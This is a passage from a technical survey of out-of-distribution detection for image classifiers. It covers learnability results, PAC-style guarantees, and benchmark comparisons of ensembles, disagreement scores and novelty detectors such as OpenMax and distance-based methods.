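Another approach is to treat "unseen" as a third class, U, and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose that 2% of inputs come from unseen classes and 49% from each of A and B. If $u(x)$ is the density of unseen-class inputs at $x$, then

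$$P(U \mid x) = \frac{0.02\,u(x)}{0.02\,u(x) + 0.49\,f_A(x) + 0.49\,f_B(x)}.$$

The training data supply $f_A$ and $f_B$ but not $u$, so someone has to choose it. Scheirer and colleagues appeal to the principle of indifference, which treats all labels as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any. They also point out that a constant density over an infinite space can't integrate to one. We can avoid this problem by spreading U evenly over a square of side 20 centred on the origin, which makes $u = 1/400$ inside it.

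At (2.5, 0.5) the known classes contribute 0.0607 to the denominator and U contributes 0.00005, so the probability of U is about 0.0008. Suppose instead that the unseen inputs are normally distributed around (2.5, 0.5) with variance 0.01. The density $u$ at that point is then 15.9, so U contributes 0.318 and its probability rises to 0.84.

| Point | Probability of U, even spread | Probability of U, tight cluster |
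|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | above 0.9999 | practically 0 |
| (2.5, 0.5) | 0.0008 | 0.84 |
| (0, 6) | above 0.9999 | practically 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.004 | practically 0 |

The two versions use the same training data and the same 2%, but their results for (3, 6) and (2.5, 0.5) are completely different. With the tight cluster, Bayes' rule assigns (3, 6) to class B, as the ensemble did.

The even spread amounts to a distance test. U becomes the most probable class at about 3.8 standard deviations from the nearer centre, or about 4.9 if the square had a side of 200. Outside the square $u$ is zero, so with a side of 20, a point at (30, 0) would be labelled B with certainty. Raising U's prior doesn't help much with near classes either. Under the even spread, U would need a prior above 96% to be more probable than B at (2.5, 0.5).

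Training a real "background" class on examples replaces this guess with data, but only for the kinds of input that someone thought to collect. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) argues that such a class is not enough to handle unknown inputs.

### Why overlap rules out a general guarantee

A better algorithm might not need the assumption about $u$. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies whether any algorithm can learn from known-class data alone to label known-class inputs correctly and reject all others. It calls the task learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available hypothesis as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every problem the algorithm might face.

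Let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs in use that come from unseen classes. The training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so the algorithm has to succeed for every value. Write $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ for the error of hypothesis $h$ on known-class inputs, $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ for its error on unseen-class inputs, and $R^{\alpha}(h)$ for its error on the mixture. Fang and colleagues prove that the task is learnable only if

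$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $\inf_h$ means the lowest value that any hypothesis can reach or approach. On the left, one hypothesis has to deal with the whole mixture. On the right, we may use a different hypothesis for each kind of input. The two sides are equal only if a single hypothesis can be about as good as both specialists.

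Overlap between the classes makes that impossible. Suppose a tenth of all digits and a tenth of all letters are plain upright strokes that nobody could tell apart, and every other case is easy. If a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs are letters, calling the strokes digits gives an error of $0.1\alpha$, and calling them letters gives $0.1(1-\alpha)$. The lowest possible error is the smaller of the two, which is 0.1% when 1% of inputs are letters, 5% when half are, and 1% when 90% are. But the right-hand side is zero for every $\alpha$, because one hypothesis has zero error on digits and another has zero error on letters.

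An algorithm that trains only on digits receives the same data whatever $\alpha$ is, so it must treat the strokes the same way at every $\alpha$. If it calls them digits, its error is as low as possible when letters are rare, but when letters make up 90% of inputs, its error is 9% instead of the achievable 1%. More digits would not change this. In general, a fixed hypothesis's error on the mixture is a straight line in $\alpha$. When the classes overlap, the lowest achievable error is a bent line, so no single hypothesis can achieve it at every $\alpha$.

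Fang and colleagues conclude that the task is not learnable over the set of all possible problems if the hypothesis space contains at least two ways of separating known from unseen classes. The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), has a similar impossibility result for the AUROC, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$.

Requiring success for every $\alpha$ is demanding. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that the task can be learnable even with overlap if the algorithm is given $\alpha$ in advance. But if the known fraction of letters is 1%, the best policy is to call every stroke a digit, which meets the definition of success and still labels every "I" as "1".

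The theorem also doesn't distinguish large overlaps from tiny ones. A normal distribution has some density everywhere, so class B overlaps even with an unseen class centred at (3, 6). If the two were equally common, the best possible boundary between them would misclassify about 0.1% of inputs. For an unseen class of the same shape centred at (2.5, 0.5), the figure would be 36%.

### Classes that do not overlap

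The task can be unlearnable even when the known and unseen classes do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri construct a counterexample in which the known class occupies the whole interval from 0 to 1 except for one point, and the unseen class occupies that point. No finite sample of the known class shows which point is missing, so an algorithm must either reject nearly everything or accept the unseen class along with the rest of the interval. The counterexample presents the same difficulty as the hole at 4.3 in the previous section, and it refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when the task is learnable.

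Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if all we know is that the classes do not overlap, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.02$ this floor is 1.96%. A rule that accepts every input has an error of 2%, so in the worst case a learning rule can do almost no better.

Further assumptions make stronger guarantees possible. The simplest is that every unseen-class input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from all known-class inputs. A rule that accepts an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example then never accepts an unseen-class input. As the training set grows, the accepted region covers more of the known class, and the rate of false alarms (known-class inputs that the rule rejects) falls toward zero. If we also know a limit on how widely the known class can spread, we can say in advance how many examples are enough.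 Without that limit, the false-alarm rate still falls toward zero, but the number of examples needed depends on the particular class.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results when the density of either the known or the unseen inputs is smooth, with a known bound on how sharply it can change. A smooth density must fall gradually near the edge of its class, so few inputs can lie right beside the boundary. Another possible assumption is that the known class occupies a convex region, meaning one without holes or dents. This is enough in one dimension, where the learner is the interval rule from the previous section, but not in two. Suppose nearly all members of a class lie on a circle and the rest lie inside it. Joining up any finite number of examples gives a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so a rule that accepts only inputs within the polygon rejects almost every new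 member of the class.

The distance rule requires a value of $\tau$ in advance, and known-class data cannot determine it. In the worked example, an unseen class at (2.5, 0.5) is in the middle of B, so no positive $\tau$ would be correct. The results do help explain why novelty detectors often perform well on benchmarks, as Garov and Chaudhuri suggest. Many benchmarks take their unseen classes from quite different images, so it is reasonable to assume a gap between known and unseen classes in those cases.

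### A guarantee from unlabelled data

An unlabeled sample of the inputs that a system meets in use can replace some of these assumptions. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a survey of freshwater insects. Biologists have a clean training set of the species they care about, but each new sample from a stream also contains other species, which Liu and colleagues call aliens. The biologists may have a fair idea of what fraction of the sample is aliens. The aim is to raise an alarm for, say, 95% of the aliens, with as few false alarms as possible.

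Their method has four steps.

1. Train a novelty detector on the clean set, so that it gives every input a score.
2. Score the clean set and the unlabelled set. Let $F_0(s)$ be the fraction of clean inputs with a score of at most $s$, and let $F_m(s)$ be the same fraction for the unlabelled set.
3. Recover the distribution of alien scores by subtraction. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs are aliens, then $F_m = (1-\alpha)F_0 + \alpha F_a$, and so

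$$F_a(s) = \frac{F_m(s) - (1-\alpha)F_0(s)}{\alpha}.$$

4. Take the highest score $s$ at which $F_a(s)$ is at most $q$, the fraction of aliens one is willing to miss, and raise an alarm for every input above it.

Suppose the unlabelled set has 10,000 inputs and $\alpha$ is 10%, so 1,000 of them are aliens. We find that 92% of the clean set and 8,330 of the unlabelled inputs score 0.6 or less. We expect 92% of the 9,000 known-class inputs, or 8,280, to score that low. The other 50 must be aliens, though we can't tell which inputs they are. A threshold of 0.6 therefore misses 5% of the aliens and raises false alarms on 8% of the known-class inputs.

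With finite data the two fractions are estimates, and dividing by a small $\alpha$ magnifies their errors. Liu and colleagues prove that the method detects at least a fraction $1 - q - \epsilon$ of the aliens, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if each set contains more than

$$\frac12 \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

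inputs. For $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$ this is about 315,000 when $\alpha$ is 10% and about 35 million when it is 1%. The bound is loose, and much smaller samples can work reasonably well. In simulations with a target of 98% and 1% aliens, the method detected 71% of them on average with 100 inputs in each set and 93% with 10,000.

The guaranteed detection rate doesn't depend on the quality of the detector, but the false alarm rate does. If an unseen class is a cloud centred at (3, 6), a threshold that catches 95% of it flags fewer than one in 10,000 known-class inputs. For a cloud centred at (2.5, 0.5), the threshold on squared distance must drop to about 0.13, and the system then sends 94% of known-class inputs to a person. It still catches 95% of the unseen class, but flagging inputs at random would work about as well. On six standard datasets with some classes held out, Liu and colleagues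 found false alarm rates between 3.6% and 26.9%. The rates were higher on images, especially on MNIST with only 1, 3 and 7 as known classes.

The method also needs $\alpha$, or at least an upper bound on it. Too high a value is safe but causes more false alarms. If we believed that 20% of the inputs in the example above were aliens, the formula would estimate that a threshold of 0.6 misses 48.5% of them, and we would lower the threshold. In the experiments on the six datasets, overstating $\alpha$ by at most one percentage point raised false alarm rates by 1 to 34 points. The proof for an upper bound also requires that aliens do not tend to score as more familiar than known-class inputs. The tight cluster at (2.5, 0.5) violates this condition, because practically all of its members have a squared distance below 1, compared with only 39% of class B.

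The most restrictive assumption is that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled set, although their share of the inputs may change. Liu and colleagues accept this assumption for insect surveys but reject it where an adversary chooses the inputs. The guarantee also doesn't cover a species that reaches the stream after the biologists took their sample, and if that species closely resembles a known one, the change won't show up in its scores.

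## Experiments: how often ensembles agree on classes held out of training

How often an ensemble agrees on an unseen class depends on the networks and the class, so it can't be determined from theory alone. To measure it, researchers train several networks on some classes, show them images from other classes, and compare the scores with those for images from the training classes.

### Digits, house numbers and dogs

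Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind in 2016. In one, they trained small networks on MNIST digits and tested them on notMNIST letters. In another, they trained on SVHN, photographs of house numbers, and tested on CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. In the third, they split ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and trained only on the dogs.

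Their main measure was the entropy of the averaged prediction, which rose on the unseen classes as they added networks to the ensemble. They compared this with Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation and runs one network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time. With dropout, the entropy stayed near zero for some of the letters, so the averaged prediction was practically certain that these letters were digits.

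Some of the rise comes from averaging itself, which can't lower the expected entropy for any kind of input, known or unseen. The result is informative because the entropy rose for letters but stayed low for digits.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also mixed the test digits with letters and measured accuracy on the inputs whose confidence exceeded a threshold. Every prediction on a letter is wrong, so accuracy at a high threshold depends largely on how many letters pass it. Dropout's accuracy was low even at high thresholds, and the ensemble's was much higher.

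In a ranking of the letters by disagreement, however, the networks agreed most on "I" and on some forms of "J" that look like a "1", and disagreed most on letters that look unlike any digit. The ensemble was therefore least useful for the letters that a person would also most easily mistake for digits. This is hard to see in a histogram of all the letters, because "I" is only one of the ten letters in notMNIST.

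### Near and far classes side by side

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, built two tests that each include both near and far unseen classes, which makes it possible to measure how much resemblance matters. The smaller test uses CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come in 20 groups of five, such as five kinds of flower. Kim and colleagues trained on two classes from each group and treated the other three as near unseen classes. The far classes were house numbers, indoor and outdoor scenes, textures and random noise.

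The larger test has 200 known classes from ImageNet. Kim and colleagues chose its near classes with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A can opener counts as near because the plunger is a known class and both are hand tools. They took the far classes from collections of food, objects and places, and removed every category that overlapped with ImageNet's.

The table compares one network, averaged over five training runs, with an ensemble of five.

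| Known classes | Unseen classes | AUROC, one network | AUROC, ensemble | FPR@95, one network | FPR@95, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (40 classes) | Near | 0.722 | 0.755 | 86.5% | 82.4% |
| | House numbers | 0.749 | 0.814 | 85.9% | 79.5% |
| | Scenes | 0.705 | 0.726 | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| | Textures | 0.707 | 0.775 | 87.9% | 82.6% |
| | Noise | 0.721 | 0.950 | 84.6% | 34.7% |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | Near | 0.775 | 0.791 | 82.3% | 80.0% |
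| | Food | 0.807 | 0.807 | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| | Objects | 0.831 | 0.870 | 69.9% | 62.9% |
| | Places | 0.833 | 0.849 | 72.0% | 69.5% |

At a threshold that accepted 95% of known-class images, the ensemble still accepted about four out of five images from near unseen classes and gave all of them a wrong label. The ensemble helped a little on near classes in both tests. On far classes, it helped a great deal with noise, moderately with house numbers and textures, and not at all with food.

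Kim and colleagues scored each input in this benchmark by averaging the five networks' predictions and taking the probability of the top label, rather than by measuring disagreement directly. They also tried the variance between the networks, which worked less well. Disagreement still affects the averaged probability indirectly. If all five networks give 0.9 to the same label, its average is 0.9. If three choose that label and two give 0.9 to another, the majority label's average is at most 0.58.

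Kim and colleagues say the ensemble does better on near classes because it is more confident about known classes and not less confident about near ones. This can't be literally right, because for any image the ensemble's top probability is at most the average of its members' top probabilities. An ensemble can therefore widen the gap only by losing less confidence on known classes than on unseen ones. Kim and colleagues' evidence is a chart of the average probabilities that each unseen class receives. The ensemble's chart is the mean of its members' charts, so it would look like a single network's whether or not the members agreed on individual images.

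In the chart, much of the probability for near classes goes to a related known class. For far classes, it usually spreads over many labels, but for textures it concentrates on "forest". A class can therefore be far in meaning from all known classes and still receive mostly one label.

Even for a single network, unseen near classes were harder to filter out than ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. On the ImageNet test, this average was 0.042 when the errors were the network's own mistakes on known classes and 0.283 when they were images from near classes. Part of the difference is because there were 10,000 near images and only about 1,900 mistakes.

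Extra training data helped with near classes in only one of the two tests. The method, called outlier exposure, also trains the network on images from other categories, teaching it to give all labels equal probability for those images. For the CIFAR-100 test, Kim and colleagues used 158 extra categories that overlapped with neither the known nor the near classes. The AUROC rose to 0.961 for house numbers and 0.977 for textures, but on near classes it was 0.711, slightly below that of a network without the extra training. In the ImageNet test, with 394 extra categories, the AUROC on near classes rose from 0.775 to 0.792, about as much as with an ensemble, and the gains on far classes were below 0.02.

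Far classes can also seem easier to detect than they are. Many earlier papers used a version of the scene images with artefacts from careless resizing, so a detector could pick out these images without recognising any scene. One well-known detector had a published AUROC of 0.982 on them, with all of CIFAR-100 as known classes. When Kim and colleagues resized the images properly and tested the detector with their 40 known classes, it scored 0.518.

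Whether a near class should count as unseen depends on the task. Kim and colleagues point out that a system that tells dogs from cats doesn't need to flag a new breed of dog, but a system that names breeds does.

### Disagreement on ImageNet

A more recent benchmark scores ensembles by a measure of epistemic uncertainty, as disagreement-based deferral would. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package of the same name, tests 23 methods with ImageNet's 1,000 categories as the known classes. The near classes come from two collections. One has 49,000 images from categories that are easy to confuse with ImageNet's. The other has 5,879 images, which its makers inspected one by one to make sure none showed a known category. The far classes come from photographs of wild species and of textures. The paper also reports a smaller test with CIFAR-10.

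| Known classes | Unseen classes | AUROC, one network | AUROC, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Near | 0.777 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.779 | 0.820 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.872 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.912 | 0.928 |

On ImageNet, the ensemble was clearly ahead on far classes and almost level on near ones. Temperature scaling, which divides a single network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, did slightly better than the ensemble on near classes, at 0.788. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's advantage was larger on near classes than on far ones. The single network's result on CIFAR-10's far classes varied by about 0.014 between runs, almost as much as the ensemble's gain.

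The ImageNet result may understate what ensembles can do. Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet networks from standard pretrained weights. If all the members started from the same weights, they were probably more alike than networks trained from different random initializations.

The benchmark's results for sub-ensembles also suggest that shared features matter a lot. A sub-ensemble takes less compute than a full ensemble because its members share most of one network and differ only in their last layers. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.502 for near unseen classes and 0.498 for far ones, about the same as guessing, although on known classes it was as good as a single network at deciding which images to reject. Hofman and colleagues do not explain the result, but members that receive the same features have few ways to disagree.

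### Three ways to measure disagreement

A system can compare its members' full probabilities or only their chosen labels. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared three measures of disagreement, each derived from a different way of penalising wrong predictions. One is the disagreement score defined earlier, $D$. Another is the average squared distance between the members' probabilities and their mean. The third counts only disagreement about the top label:

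$$V(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\max_k p_m(k) - p_m(\hat k)\right],$$

where $\hat k$ is the top label of the averaged prediction. For a member that also prefers $\hat k$, the bracket is zero. For a member that prefers another label, it is the margin by which it does so. $V$ is therefore zero whenever the vote is unanimous, however much the probabilities differ.

Here are the three measures for the four simplified cases that introduced $D$, with five networks and "1" and "7" as the only labels.

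| Probability each network gives to "1" | Disagreement score $D$ | Squared distance | Vote-based score $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 from all five | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 from four, 0.60 from one | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.95 from three, 0.05 from two | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 from all five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the vote-based score misses the difference between the members in the second row.

Hofman and colleagues trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and tested them on three other image datasets. CIFAR-100 is the most similar to CIFAR-10, Places365 has photographs of scenes, and SVHN has house numbers.

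| Unseen classes | AUROC, $D$ | AUROC, squared distance | AUROC, $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The vote-based score was worse by about 0.1 on every dataset. How closely the unseen classes resembled the known ones made little difference here, since the figures for CIFAR-100 lie between those for the other two datasets.

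When Hofman and colleagues had models choose which examples people should label next, choosing by the vote-based score took the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy. Every example in that task belongs to a listed class, so a split vote is a good sign that the models would learn from the correct label. The researchers caution that results on unseen classes also depend on which images the tester selects, so the best measure in one test may not be the best in another.

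### The share of unanimous votes

The AUROC does not directly give the share of unseen-class images on which all members choose the same label. For the vote-based score, we can work out limits on that share because every unanimous vote scores exactly zero.

Let $u$ be the share of unseen-class images with a unanimous vote and $k$ the same share for known-class images. The AUROC, written $A$, compares random pairs of one known-class and one unseen-class image. There are four cases:

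- If both votes are unanimous, the scores tie, and the pair counts as half a success.
- If only the vote on the known-class image is unanimous, the detector ranks the pair correctly.
- If only the vote on the unseen-class image is unanimous, the detector ranks the pair wrongly.
- If both votes are split, the detector is right in some unknown fraction of cases, between 0 and 1.

Adding these up gives

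$$k(1-u) + \tfrac12 ku \;\le\; A \;\le\; (1-u) + \tfrac12 ku,$$

and solving for $u$,

$$2\left(1-\frac{A}{k}\right) \;\le\; u \;\le\; \frac{1-A}{1-k/2}.$$

For CIFAR-100, $A$ is 0.762, so $u$ is at most 47.6% for any $k$. A tighter limit requires an assumption about $k$. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 are usually accurate, so the vote is plausibly unanimous on 90% to 95% of known-class images.

| Unseen classes | Unanimous share if $k$ is 90% | Unanimous share if $k$ is 95% |
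|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 31–43% | 40–45% |
| Places365 | 32–44% | 40–46% |
| SVHN | 28–41% | 37–43% |

Under that assumption, a rule that defers whenever the votes differ would accept 30% to 45% of the unseen-class images, each with a wrong label that every member voted for. It would also defer 5% to 10% of the known-class images. These rough figures come from averages over three training runs, and a larger ensemble would be unanimous less often.

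The disagreement score has a higher AUROC because it detects some of these images from small differences in probability. Neither measure detects an image on which the members give nearly identical probabilities. The average also doesn't show which classes are affected. An AUROC of 0.86 could mean that every unseen class is moderately hard to detect, or that most are easy and a few are as hard as "I". In the second case, the system would make the same error almost every time one of those few classes appeared.

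### Larger models and shrinking disagreement

Disagreement also depends on the size of the models. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them as 24 single networks, 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. For each grouping, he averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between groups. He tested on SVHN house numbers, which are classes the networks had not seen in training.

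Both the disagreement on house numbers and the AUROC fell as the groups grew. Kirsch describes the fall in AUROC as modest, but large enough to separate the best methods from simple baselines.

The arithmetic is easy to follow for the squared measure. Suppose the probability that a network gives to some label varies between networks with variance $\sigma^2$. Divide the 24 networks into $S$ equal groups. The expected variance between the group averages is

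$$\frac{(S-1)\,\sigma^2}{24}.$$

That is $0.96\,\sigma^2$ for 24 single networks and $0.04\,\sigma^2$ for two groups of 12. Most of the reduction comes from averaging within the groups, and the rest comes from comparing two groups instead of 24 networks. The 24 networks still differ as much as before, but nearly all of the difference is now within the groups, where the measure doesn't include it. Kirsch shows that the disagreement score also splits exactly into a between-group part and a within-group part.

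He hypothesizes that a single wide network behaves like one of these groups, because each layer averages over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten networks at various widths on MNIST digits and showed them Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images in the same format. Wider networks disagreed less on both digits and clothing, although their accuracy on digits hardly changed. Young's collapse theorem predicts a similar loss of disagreement from longer training.

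On clothing, however, the AUROC improved slightly with width. This is possible because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score fell to a fifth of its former value, the AUROC would stay the same, but an image that used to score 0.30 would score 0.06, and a system that defers above 0.10 would accept it. Someone who replaces the models in such a system with larger ones would therefore need to choose a new threshold.

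Kirsch was reproducing an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath, who, he reports, found that detection became considerably worse with similar networks trained on CIFAR-10. So the harm from width varies with the data. Two of Kirsch's other experiments do not test unseen classes. One is a regression problem with a single input variable, and the other uses ImageNet-v2, a harder test set with the same categories as ImageNet. He also notes that his results do not prove that internal averaging is the cause.

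### Ensembles built to differ

The members of an ordinary ensemble differ only by chance, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested that deliberately decorrelating their predictions might improve results. One way is to train the members to give different answers on unlabelled inputs while still fitting the labelled ones. This could help with the letter "I" only if the unlabelled inputs include letters or something similar. If they also include ordinary "1"s, the training would encourage disagreement on those too, and the system would defer more digits.

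Kirsch built an ensemble from the widest of his digit networks by training ten masks, each of which keeps some of the network's weights and removes the others. The training rewarded masks for being accurate on digits and for differing from one another. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width, but they did not improve detection. On clothing images, the entropy of the original network's prediction was a better detector than the entropy of the ten averaged predictions.

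Another approach is to withhold different known classes from each member, but this does not help by itself if the members only vote on labels. Suppose we train five networks on digits, each without two of the ten, so that every digit is missing from exactly one network. Four networks then label a real "1" correctly and the fifth labels it as some other digit, so a rule that defers on any split vote would defer on every digit. If we ignore the network that never learned "1", the other four agree on the label "1" for a real "1", but they also agree on it for the letter "I".

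*Novelty Detection in MultiClass Scenarios with Incomplete Set of Class Labels* (Vinokurov and Weinshall, 2016) instead trains an ensemble and uses the withheld classes as practice for recognising unseen ones.

1. Set aside about a tenth of the known classes and train a network on the rest.
2. Show the network images from both groups, and for each image compute the ratio of its highest score to its second-highest. The ratio tends to be lower for classes that the network has never seen.
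3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. It uses this ratio and the typical ratio for the label that the network chose.

The novelty score of a new image is the number of members that vote "novel". Members that had set aside the predicted class do not vote, because they learned to treat that class as novel. The method is closer to novelty detection than to disagreement-based deferral, because a high score means the members agree that the image is novel.

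Vinokurov and Weinshall tested it on CIFAR-100, with 11 classes held out completely, and on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, with 26 held out. They compared it with two simpler scores: the ratio without training on withheld classes, and the highest confidence. They also tested groups of five images known to share one class, as when a biologist takes several samples from one bacterial colony. The table gives AUROC.

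| Score | CIFAR-100, one image | Caltech-256, one image | CIFAR-100, five images | Caltech-256, five images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld-class ensemble | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Ratio alone | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Highest confidence | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

For single images, the ensemble's gain over using the highest confidence was 0.05 on CIFAR-100, which is within the variation between runs, and 0.11 on Caltech-256, which is well outside it. Distance to the nearest training examples scored 0.66 on Caltech-256, almost as high as the ensemble. Results for groups of five images were much better, but they require knowing that the five images belong together. The ensembles had 27 members for CIFAR-100 and 40 for Caltech-256, and results were only slightly worse with as few as five members.

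The Caltech-256 test was also easier than a real deployment in one respect. Its networks used features from Overfeat, a network already trained on ImageNet, which may have reflected some of the classes that the experiment treated as unseen. Each test drew its withheld and unseen classes at random from a single collection, which ensured the resemblance between them that the method depends on. If every class available to withhold is easy to tell from the rest, as an "8" is from a "1", training the members on those classes gives them no examples of a class as close to a known one as "I" is to "1".

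## Experiments: novelty detectors on held-out classes, alone and combined with ensembles

Vinokurov and Weinshall trained an ensemble to score images for novelty. Most novelty detectors need only one network, already trained on the known classes. They run a new input through it and compare the network's outputs with those for the training data.

### How the detectors compute their scores

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax, an early novelty detector for deep networks, moves part of a label's score to an extra "unknown" label.

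1. For each known class, average the network's scores over the training images of that class that the network labels correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. It gives the probability that an image at a given distance is an outlier for the class.
3. For a new image, take the ten labels with the highest scores. Multiply each score by the image's outlier probability for that class and by a weight, which is 0.9 for the top label, 0.8 for the next and so on. Move the resulting amount to "unknown".
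4. Convert all 1,001 scores into probabilities. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose an image scores 10 for "hammerhead shark" and 6 for "great white shark", with every other score far lower. An ordinary network gives "hammerhead" a probability of 0.98. If the outlier probabilities are 0.95 and 0.5, OpenMax moves 8.55 (10 × 0.95 × 0.9) from "hammerhead" and 2.4 (6 × 0.5 × 0.8) from "great white" to "unknown". The scores are then 10.95 for "unknown", 3.6 for "great white" and 1.45 for "hammerhead", so OpenMax rejects the image.

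Class-distance detectors use the features instead of the scores. The usual one is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean,

$$d(x) = \min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k),$$

where $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies in the training data and which features vary together. Take two features that each have a spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An input one unit above the class mean on both features scores 1.05. An input one unit above on one feature and one unit below on the other is just as far away in plain distance, but it scores 20, because the two features nearly always rise and fall together in the training data.

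A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training example instead of to a class mean. This matters when a class has several forms. Suppose some people write 7 with a crossbar and others without, and a single feature puts the two forms at 3 and −3, each with a spread of 0.5. An input at 0 is at the class mean, so the class-distance detector gives it the lowest possible novelty score. With a thousand training examples, the input is almost certainly more than one unit from all of them, so the nearest-neighbour detector flags it.

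A newer detector measures how little an input would have to change to get a different label. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, define the score as

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq \hat y}\frac{\lVert c_k - z\rVert}{\lVert z - \mu\rVert},$$

where $K$ is the number of known classes, $\hat y$ is the predicted label, $\mu$ is the mean of all the training features and $c_k$ is the "counterfactual" for class $k$. In the simplest version, $c_k$ is the closest training example with label $k$. Here a low score is suspect, because unseen-class inputs tend to lie nearer to the boundaries.

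In the earlier example with two round classes, we can replace the distance to $c_k$ with the distance to the boundary. The score is then 1 at the centre of class B and 0.45 at (3, 6), the remote point that the ensemble unanimously labelled "B". It is 0.98 at (2.5, 0.5), which passes as an ordinary member of B. It is 0 at (0, 1), which lies halfway between A and B, so this detector scores an ambiguous point as novel.

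### Where distance catches a confident mistake

The fooling images in Bendale and Boult's test make a network nearly certain of a label that a person would not see in the image, so a threshold on confidence does little against them. OpenMax compares the whole pattern of 1,000 scores with the average pattern for the class. A real photograph of a hammerhead also raises the scores of other sharks, whales and large fish. A fooling image raises the "hammerhead" score but leaves those other scores low, so its pattern is far from the hammerhead average. Over the whole test set, OpenMax got 9,847 more images right than the plain network.

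More recent detectors show the same advantage on photographs of unseen classes far from the training classes. Stoica and colleagues compared their detector with eight others on networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives the FPR@95 for four of the nine. "Confidence" is the probability of the top label.

| Unseen classes | Confidence | Class distance | Nearest neighbour | Counterfactual distance |
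|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 66.1% | 83.6% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Wild species | 35.4% | 58.1% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Textures | 44.4% | 58.1% | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| Varied photographs | 35.2% | 67.9% | 32.9% | 1.6% |

The system accepts about a quarter of the textures with the nearest-neighbour detector and 44% with confidence. The difference comes from images that the network labels confidently although their features are unlike those of the training images. On the near classes, however, confidence does better than any of the three distances. The class-distance detector is worst everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.585 on near classes.

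The 1.6% in the last row is surprising, since the best of the other eight detectors accepted 27.2% of the same images. A gap that large in a single paper needs replication before anyone relies on it.

Stoica and colleagues also trained a small network on the digits 0 to 5 and treated 6 to 9 as unseen. Their detector had an AUROC of 89.20% and an FPR@95 of 44.26%, so at the threshold that accepts 95% of known digits, the system would accept nearly half of the unseen ones as digits from 0 to 5. In one case, the network labelled an 8 as a 3, although in its features the 8 was closer to the training 2s than to the training 3s. A person who sees those neighbours side by side can tell that none of them matches. Stoica and colleagues present this as an illustration and have not yet measured whether showing the neighbours helps users.

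### Features that cannot separate the classes

In all these methods, the features limit what the detector can find. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this to argue against the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence scores measure whether its label is in doubt. Neither measures whether the input comes from a class outside the training data, and the researchers argue that no adjustment of the scores can fix this.

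In their simplest experiment, they train a network on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network is 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs, which were not in the training data, overlap almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. To tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, a network needs features such as fur and legs, which dogs share. Five separately trained networks would probably all learn such features and label dogs as cats, so there is little reason to expect an ensemble to help.

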